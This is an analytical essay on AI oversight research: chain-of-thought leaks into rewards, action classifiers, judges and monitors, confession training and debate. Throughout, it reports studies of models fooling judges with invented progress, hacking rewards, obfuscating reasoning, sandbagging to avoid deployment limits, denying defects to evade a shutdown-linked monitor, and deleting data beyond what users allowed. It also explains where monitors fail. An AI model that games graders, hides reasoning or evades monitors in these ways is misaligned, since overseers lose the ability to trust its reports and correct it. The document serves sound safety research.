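Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's error happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel, any of which could expose the CoT by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. A training environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and the code that scores the result.

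One test is to read exactly what the grader or reward code received in a random sample of episodes. If reasoning leaks into the reward in a share p of episodes, the chance that a random sample of n episodes contains no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the leak rates found at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of episodes that leak | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
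| 8% | 0.02% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1.5% | 22% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 5% |

Someone reading a hundred samples would almost certainly have caught the larger error at Anthropic, as long as they knew that the CoT should not be in the grader's input. Where a company has not made its priorities clear, as with Opus 4, a reader might see the CoT there and not recognize it as an error.

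Random sampling is a poor way to find a leak that affects 0.01% of episodes, but leaks are rarely spread evenly. If all the leaking episodes fall in the last 1% of training, one episode in a hundred leaks in that stage, and 300 samples from it would find the leak about 95% of the time. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the checks on influential stages like this one. Reading a few inputs from every environment would also help, because an environment with faulty code will probably leak in most of its episodes.

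The other test can run automatically on a large scale. The developer changes only the CoT in a finished episode, leaving the actions and answer as they were, and computes the reward again. If the reward comes from an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input, any change in the reward shows that the CoT affected it.

A language model grader may give different scores to the same input, so the developer has to distinguish real effects from this random variation. Suppose the grader scores out of ten, with a random error of about one point each time. Comparing 100 altered episodes with their originals would reveal an average effect as small as about 0.3 points, and comparing 10,000 would reveal one as small as about 0.03.

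The result also depends on the replacement text. If the developer swaps in CoTs from other episodes, some rewards may rise and others fall, and these changes may cancel out in the average. A grader might also change the reward only when the reasoning admits to cheating or to a bad goal. A test with neutral text could easily miss that kind of leak, so the developer has to insert such an admission and see whether the reward drops. Redwood Research worries most about this case in OpenAI's evidence.

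Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of one person's work. A process that caught most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, and might have protected Mythos. It would not cover the filters that choose which old transcripts a new model imitates, because they act before any reward exists. A developer would need to record separately what each of those filters could read and what it discarded.

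## Do reviewers decide better when they read the agent's reasons?

Keeping reasoning out of the reward protects an agent's future explanations. Leaving it out of an approval or a score also affects the current decision, because the reviewer has less information. Experiments suggest that reading the agent's reasons improves reviewers' decisions when the reasons point to a problem, but worsens them when the reasons explain a problem away.

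### A classifier that never reads the agent's prose

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and they accepted 93% of the time. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. For riskier actions, such as shell commands, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands to be run. The software removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the commands and everything the tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action.

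The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage looks at the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
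| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases are the most realistic test of what the classifier misses, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, but that is only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. Showing it the agent's prose would do little to correct this mistake, because only the user can give permission.

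When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on the 52 cases, though Anthropic doesn't report by how much. This is the closest thing to a field test of whether an agent's reasons help an approver, but it can't settle the question, because Anthropic added the messages and the tool results together. Anthropic suspects that the extra text makes the record harder for the classifier to follow and gives the agent more opportunity to present its actions favorably. Only the second explanation involves persuasion. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to test the messages and the tool results one at a time, on many more than 52 cases.

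A version of the classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore helped the classifier in a way that the agent's words apparently did not.

Anthropic admits that its design loses information about where a command's details came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because showing the classifier tool results could expose it to hostile instructions from outsiders. Restoring the agent's prose would do little to help, since an agent that had invented an identifier could also claim to have looked it up.

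### What Anthropic changed by August 2026

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company later gave the classifier more information without letting it read the agent's prose. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic mainly added more context about the environment. For instance, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before code leaves the machine. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

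In the branch example, such a check could show whether the branches are in the main branch, which the agent only asserts in its explanation, but not what the user meant by "old" or why the agent chose those branches.

Anthropic also compared auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

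The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The study also didn't vary whether anyone read the agent's reasons. It shows that a classifier that doesn't see the agent's prose can do much better than a distracted person, but not that seeing the prose would make the classifier worse.

### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

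*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic's test could not do. The researchers collected 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. They had another model rewrite the agents' reasoning to make a verdict of success more likely, but left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models that can read text and images judged whether each agent had completed its task.

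In one example, an agent was asked to book a stay in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake when shown the agent's original reasoning. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. Shown this version, the judge passed the booking, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

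Invented progress of this kind raised the false positive rate, the share of failed tasks that the judge passed, the most. For GPT-4o, the rate rose by 27.3 percentage points, a relative rise of 93.8%, which implies an increase from about 29% to 56%. Reasoning that sounded more confident but added no false claims typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points. Reasoning rewritten to seem slow and careful had a smaller effect.

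The researchers then warned the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the actions and screenshots instead. The table shows how much invented progress raised the false positive rate with and without that warning.

| Judge | Rise without the warning | Rise with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
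| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

Judges with stronger visual reasoning were less easily misled, so newer models may do better than these, but a warning alone was not enough for any of the four. Taking a majority vote over many judgments also helped somewhat but required much more computation.

These defences made the judges stricter in general. The rewritten text reversed correct failure verdicts up to 30% to 40% less often when the judges were strongly warned or the reasoning was removed. But recall, the share of successful tasks that the judge recognises as successful, fell by 10 to 20 points.

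The researchers also removed the original, unedited reasoning to see what it had contributed. Recall fell for many of the judges, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. This drop directly measures what a reviewer loses by ignoring honest reasons. A web agent's actions are often just clicks on numbered parts of a page, and a judge may not understand why the agent clicked there unless the agent explains it.

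Rewriting text afterwards is artificial, so the researchers also ran two live agents, both using the same model, on 50 web tasks. They told one agent to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. One judge overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points and the other by 22.9. The instructions could also have changed how the agents acted, but the two completed nearly the same share of tasks, which suggests that this made little difference to the results.

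If such a judge's verdicts count towards an evaluation score, a developer comparing these two agents could pick the confident one because of its style. If the verdicts count towards the reward, the developer would be training agents to report progress they haven't made.

### Monitors that catch more when they read the reasoning

OpenAI's results seem to suggest the opposite. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, GPT-5 Thinking acted as the monitor in three conditions. It read only the chain of thought (CoT), only the actions, tool results and final answer, or all of these.

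The monitor generally did best when it read everything, and it did much better with the chain of thought (CoT) alone than with only the actions and the answer. OpenAI reports that leaving out the CoT made monitoring far less effective in almost every setting it studied, across 13 evaluations. Letting a monitor reason for longer also helped more when it could read the CoT.

An agent's reasons can help reviewers check complex work. OpenAI has pointed out that a reviewer might never find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code, but would have little trouble finding it if the agent kept writing that it meant to cheat.

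Two details limit what these results imply for approvals. OpenAI's "action-only" monitor did read one kind of explanation, the agent's final answer to the user. So the experiment measures the value of the CoT, and doesn't compare monitors that read the agent's prose with monitors that, like Anthropic's classifier, read none of it. OpenAI also found a small number of cases in its own training runs where text in an agent's final response fooled the monitor. The agent appeared to have written that text to fool a reward model.

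The CoT also helped much less in a test with broken tools, where the model misbehaved by claiming to have finished an impossible task. A model doesn't need to plan a lie like that, so its CoT may contain nothing for the monitor to find. An approver who relies on the agent's report of what it has finished faces much the same problem.

### Why the same text can help and mislead

OpenAI's monitors looked for misbehaviour in reasoning that the agents had written for themselves, and the reasoning helped when it incriminated the agent. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* instead looked for success in reasoning that another model had written to impress them, and it misled them when it made the agent look successful.

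Incriminating and exonerating statements differ in how easily a bad agent can produce them. Imagine 1,000 sessions in which an agent deletes branches. In 100 of them, the bad sessions, it has no authority to do so. The agent admits to guessing in 40 of the bad sessions and 9 of the 900 good ones, so 40 of the 49 sessions with an admission are bad, or 82%. The agent also writes that the branches are "already in the main branch" in 50 of the bad sessions and 630 of the good ones. Of the 680 sessions with that reassurance, 50 are bad, or 7%, hardly less than the 10% rate across all sessions.

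Reassurance becomes even less informative once the agent learns that reassuring reviewers gets its commands approved. The agent has no such incentive to make false admissions, since they would only get its commands blocked. The pressure to win approval can make true admissions rarer, but those that remain are still worth acting on if agents seldom say they guessed when they didn't.

An agent's reassurance can do harm even when the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that biased reasoning or rationalisation in a CoT could unintentionally mislead a monitor. An overeager agent may sincerely believe that the user wanted the remote branches deleted, and that belief will make its explanation sound more reasonable.

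How much a reviewer gains from reading the agent's reasons also depends on what the actions reveal. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, found that the actions alone were enough to identify about 77% of the reward hacks in one dataset. Their monitors needed the reasoning to catch the other 23%, so a developer who stopped reading it would mainly lose the ability to catch those hacks.

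### May reasons raise suspicion but never lower it?

One way to use incriminating text without being taken in by exonerating text is to judge each action twice. The reviewer first gives it a suspicion score without reading the agent's prose, then gives it another after reading the prose, and keeps the higher of the two:

suspicion = max(score without the prose, score with the prose)

A developer could get the same effect by running a classifier like Anthropic's alongside a CoT monitor and blocking an action if either flags it. Anthropic describes the two methods as complementary, because the classifier can catch a harmful action whose reasoning looks innocent, and a CoT monitor can catch harmful intent that the action itself doesn't reveal.

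Under this rule, nothing the agent writes can win approval for an action that the reviewer would have blocked without an explanation. But this also means that a good explanation can't reverse a mistaken block. Take the 1,000 deletion sessions again, with invented figures for the reviewers. Without the explanations, a reviewer blocks 60 of the 100 bad deletions and 36 of the 900 good ones. After reading them, the reviewer blocks 30 more bad deletions and 18 more good ones. The rule allows these extra blocks, so the totals are 90 bad deletions and 54 good ones.

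Suppose the reviewer could also use the prose to clear an action. The reviewer might then release 27 of the 36 good deletions that looked suspicious, but also 15 of the 60 bad ones. In total, the reviewer would block 75 bad deletions and 27 good ones. In this example, the suspicion-only rule blocks 15 more bad deletions, but also 27 more good ones.

That may be a good tradeoff for approvals, because a short delay does much less harm than an irreversible deletion. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

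The rule is a worse tradeoff for evaluation scores and rewards. A judge that followed it could pass a task only if it would also have passed it without the reasoning, so false claims of progress could never raise its false positive rate above that of a judge without the reasoning. But it would also fail at least as many genuine successes as that judge, which for o4-mini lowered recall by up to 13 points. Training that wrongly penalised so many successes would teach the agent the wrong lessons about the task itself.

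Another weakness of the rule is that the agent gains nothing by explaining itself. An agent that writes "the user may have meant only the local branches" risks having its command blocked, and it may avoid the block by making the same guess without writing it down. If blocked actions also lower the reward, training will favour saying less.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model responded mainly by writing much less. Later in training, its chains of thought stopped getting shorter but became even less informative, and some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The experiment rewarded obfuscation directly, so we can't infer from it how fast a suspicion-only rule would have the same effect.

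If a developer tried to prevent this by treating silence as suspicious, an agent could lower suspicion by writing something, which the rule was meant to rule out. Training would then favour whatever text was just enough to satisfy the reviewer. Silence is also becoming a poor sign of guilt, since recent models can do a good deal of honest work without writing out their reasoning.

Asking the agent follow-up questions is more promising. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor what they wrote in response. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the new CoT the models wrote before replying. The replies helped less, and OpenAI concluded that models were not forthcoming with the user. The method works only while training puts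 no pressure on the follow-up CoT, so the developer would have to keep it out of the reward too.

A reviewer can also use a reassuring explanation to decide what to check. If the agent says that the branches are already in the main branch, software can test this in seconds, and a result that confirms it can safely lower suspicion. Auditors similarly look for other evidence before they rely on what a company's managers tell them. Checking explanations recovers much of the information that the suspicion-only rule discards, but only for claims that somebody can check. Claims about what the user meant usually have to be checked with the user.

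### How people respond to AI explanations

Human reviewers also tend to decide better with an AI's reasons when the AI is right, and worse when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people recruited online, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

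When the fact-checker was right, people without help judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly. Those who saw its search results and quotations from web pages got 79.3% right, and those who also saw its reasoning and verdicts got 84% to 86%. When the fact-checker was wrong, people without help got 61.5% right, and those who saw only the search results and quotations got 64.0%, not significantly more. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people without help.

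Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Reasoning shown without a verdict did not clearly mislead people, and neither did an overall verdict shown by itself. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score. An agent that asks for approval usually presents both a verdict and reasoning, since its request implies that the action is right and its explanation supports that.

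The benefit also depended on the reviewers' skill. In a later round, the participants had more practice and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave 125 people with a high-school education questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats.

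| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, though their figures show some benefit from the reasoning. People who read it accepted many more right answers, and no more wrong ones, than people who saw only the answer, who were the least accurate group. They were also as accurate as people who read arguments on both sides. However, the full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers, which is what matters most in oversight.

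Arguments for and against reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points. Each of these percentages comes from only about 100 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the study by Jain and colleagues, seeing two opposing accounts from the fact-checker neither misled people nor helped them.

The participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, but they were right 67% of the time when they found it unhelpful. A developer who rewarded explanations for seeming helpful could therefore make reviewers less accurate.

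### When following the AI pays off

Some studies are more favourable to explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training answered questions about radiology reports. Explanations raised the accuracy of their final answers from 76.4% to 88.9% in cases where the AI was right and people's first understanding tended to be wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them.

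The assistant in that study was better than unaided reviewers on every requirement they had to check, so agreeing with it usually helped. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong by design. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that experiment, a one-sided argument would raise their overall accuracy from about 60% to 72%, but they would also accept slightly more of the wrong answers. That would be a success for a company that measures average accuracy, but not for a safety team that relies on reviewers to catch rare and serious errors.

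People can also accept an AI's wrong suggestions without reading any explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So removing the reasons from an approval request would not stop reviewers from agreeing too readily.

Reviewers of real agents face much longer records than participants did in most of these studies. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people reviewing a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small but consequential errors. Concentrating on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much.

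Developers seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to act. But a plan is also an explanation, and the agent may not follow it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A user who studies the plan and then approves every command has mostly reviewed the agent's description of its work.

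A company can't tell from its approval records whether reading the agent's reasons helps its reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same if a company records only whether reviewers accepted or rejected something. To find out, the company would have to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and show the agent's reasons to a random half of the reviewers. If reading the reasons raised the share of dangerous commands that reviewers refused from 14% to 20%, a study the size of Anthropic's would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

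## Can a model be rewarded for explaining itself without learning to persuade?

The experiments that damaged monitorability most rewarded explanations that looked innocent. A developer could instead reward explanations that are accurate, or that help a reader predict what the model will do. If that worked, keeping explanations out of every reward would waste a useful training signal. But a person or program has to judge accuracy, and the model may learn to persuade that judge too.

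### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second report that a model writes after its answer. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the developer rewards the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer, asks for a confession.
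3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed. It assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the confession, so the answer keeps whatever reward it earned.

A model that cheats can therefore collect one reward for cheating and another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line that lets wrongdoers report themselves and keep what they gained. In the branch example, the agent could admit that it had deleted remote branches on a guess and still keep any reward it got for deleting them.

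OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

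In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made confessions that followed misbehavior more likely to state plainly that the model had failed an objective. The other confessions were mostly right even before training and changed little.

One test had the opposite result. The model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, a warning that leads some models to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model more often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay under the limit.

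### Why admitting a hack can pay better than denying it

OpenAI doesn't assume the confession grader is hard to fool. In one experiment, it used the same weak model to grade both answers and confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

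Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the chances of success. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling them. Hacking then earns more. Suppose that denying the hack afterwards also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader. An admission can point to the exact line that cheats, which even a weak grader can check. Confessing pays better if

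P(grader accepts a true admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial)

This condition is easiest to meet for blatant hacks. Suppose instead that an agent tampers with a measurement so subtly that the grader would accept a denial 99% of the time, but would accept a true admission only 95% of the time because it sometimes misunderstands the account. Training would then favour the denial, and the developer would get false reports about the misbehaviour that is hardest to find in other ways.

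The grader isn't told whether the answer really complied. This lets OpenAI use confessions in any training task, including those where nobody knows the right answer, but a confession is only as reliable as the grader's ability to check it. Barak and colleagues add that confessions may miss "unknown unknowns", because a model may answer honestly only about the problems someone thought to ask about.

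Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked models about hidden tendencies they might have picked up from a teacher model. One model had learned from a harmless teacher, yet it described specific, sinister-sounding goals, and the details depended largely on the question. An admission in an unrewarded chain of thought (CoT) is good evidence partly because the model gains nothing by making it. A rewarded confession lacks that advantage if the grader accepts admissions more readily than denials.

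### Which reports should the grader check?

A grader with limited time might focus on reports in which the model admits something. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this backfires. In the paper's setup, a model answers a question and then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question influenced its answer. The checker changes one part at a time and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared gap between its rating and that frequency.

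Suppose that changing one part of a question alters the answer half the time, so the true rating is 0.5. If the checker makes only three changes, an honest model loses about 0.083 points on average through chance alone. If the checker tests only parts the model rated as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating the part 0. If the checker chooses parts without regard to the ratings, a model that rates the part 0 loses an average of 0.25 points more than an honest model whenever the checker tests that part, so the model scores better by rating honestly.

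Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do. When its ratings determined which parts were checked, it rated only 63% of the parts truthfully and the rest at 0. A bonus for each rating that the checker tested led the agent instead to claim influence from parts that had none. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the ratings raised the share it rated truthfully to about 98%.

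Real language models mostly chose the dishonest report when the researchers showed them the reward for each report. When the models knew only the rules, they exploited those rules much less. This is somewhat reassuring about current models, but reinforcement learning could still teach the dishonest strategy by trial and error. A developer who rewards confessions should check some that admit nothing as closely as those that admit something, and be wary of giving extra reward for admissions.

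### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues, whose training made a model's hidden hacks easier to detect, do not use a judge of honesty. They reward a CoT for how much it reveals about the output that follows. In symbols, they try to increase the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X)

where X is the prompt, Z is the CoT and O is the output. This measures how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt.

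To estimate it, the software has the model make several attempts at the same prompt. It then calculates how probable the model finds each output after the CoT that actually came before it, and after the CoTs from all the attempts. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, n is the number of attempts and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own CoT and 0.1 after each of the other three CoTs. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A CoT that contains only "Output code" fits every program about equally well, so it gets almost no reward.

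The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels for bad outputs and no monitor that the model could learn to fool. But the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the outputs that follow a given CoT can differ from the original model's. They also cap the reward for the clearest quarter of CoTs, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

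They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons.

| Model | What had damaged its reasoning | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A reward for brevity | Average monitorability of 3.48 out of 4 on science questions | 56% of the loss recovered, 80% of the saving in length kept |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A reward for passing visible tests and evading a CoT monitor | Hacked in 86% of attempts; monitor caught 1.4% of hacks | Hacked in 27%; monitor caught 37% |
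| GPT-OSS-120B, as a customer-support agent | Documents that taught it to hide product defects and described a monitor that could lead to its shutdown | Denied a defect in 56% of cases; monitor caught 40% of denials | Denied a defect in 25%; monitor caught 93% |

Multiplying these rates gives the rate of undetected misbehaviour. Undetected hacks by the coding model fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%, and undetected denials by the support agent fell from about 34% of cases to 2%.

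Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. When Anwar and colleagues gave the retrained coding model's reasoning to the old model, the old model wrote correct code about as often as the retrained one. Training had mainly made the model more likely to reason in ways that already led to honest solutions. A developer will welcome that, but an investigator who wants to know what the old model's reasoning concealed should keep a copy of that model, because the new model's more candid reasoning partly describes different behaviour.

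Without the limit on private meanings, the monitor caught 55% of the coding model's hacks, but false alarms rose from 4% to 20% and the share of correct programs fell from 49% to 21%.

Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the gains persist after further training or when a model actively tries to evade monitoring. They also have not extended the method to agents that take many steps, where generating and scoring alternative continuations would take more compute.

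### Can text predict an output and still mislead about its cause?

An agent might write "these branches are stale, so I will delete them" before every deletion, and only then. A reader could use that sentence to predict every deletion. But if the agent really deletes branches because a tidy repository has earned it high scores, the stated reason is false.

An earlier paper by the same group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, acknowledges the problem. It proves that a CoT must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that such information is not enough. A rationalisation or a copy of the answer also carries it. If Y is the property of the output that the monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, the information divides into two parts:

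I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part covers the property, and the second everything else about the output. A CoT can score well on the second part by describing a program's variable names in detail, without revealing whether the program cheats.

The later experiments suggest that this was not the main source of the gains. Removing copied answers from the chains of thought hardly changed the monitorability scores. In the coding and customer-support experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the model's behaviour more after training than before, so the text seemed to influence the output more. The researchers found no such increase on separate safety benchmarks.

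How much this matters depends on why someone is reading the explanation. An engineer who learns in time that an agent will delete remote branches can stop it without knowing its reason, but preventing the next deletion requires knowing what would have made the agent act differently.

Hase and Potts train models for this second purpose in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). They ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model reads the CoT written with the cue and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. Hase and Potts check this prediction against the first model's actual answer, so a reason that only sounds plausible is not enough. They then train the first model towards CoTs that lead to correct predictions and away from those that don't. When a CoT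 fails, they have the model rewrite it so that it mentions the cue's influence.

In one case, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion and agreed with it, but didn't disclose that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Its answer still followed the user's opinion, but a reader could now see why.

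On one dataset, the monitor's detection of cue influence rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When Hase and Potts used changes such as asking about a different substance, predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. On some datasets, that improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. The method also did little for cues that argued against an answer. Training on cues didn't help with the more general changes, and training on those changes didn't help with cues, so a developer can't assume that a model trained to admit one kind of influence will admit others.

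### Adding an opponent

Another way to limit persuasion is to train a verifier to resist it. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes a solution and a weaker verifier estimates whether it is correct. A "sneaky" version of the first model writes convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier learns to reject them. In theory, the honest solutions that the verifier still accepts are ones a weak reader can check.

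This reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained this way solved 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee split the work between a solver, trained only for correct answers, and a translator, trained to rewrite the solver's solutions in checkable form. Accuracy was 57.0% without the translator and 56.9% with it. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

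Their design also shows that an explanation can be checkable without being faithful. The translator's proof can establish that an answer is right even if the solver reached it another way. That hardly matters in mathematics, but if an agent deleted branches, a sound argument that it was allowed to do so doesn't reveal why it did.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an opponent challenges the model's answer while the judge is deciding. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the proposed solution, the model learned to make wrong answers convincing, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When a critic attacked each solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solution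 lost, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers.

The critic could learn to persuade too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room for valid but complicated objections. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that even a little noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately damage what the models learn.

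Debate can help people as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still not far above guessing, while talking to a single advocate left it at about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

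The single advocate in that study had to defend whichever statement it was given, true or false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this rule can make a lone advocate look worse than it is, because it may have to argue for an answer it would never have chosen. An agent explaining its own action usually doesn't have to do that, so the comparison probably overstates how much an opponent would help.

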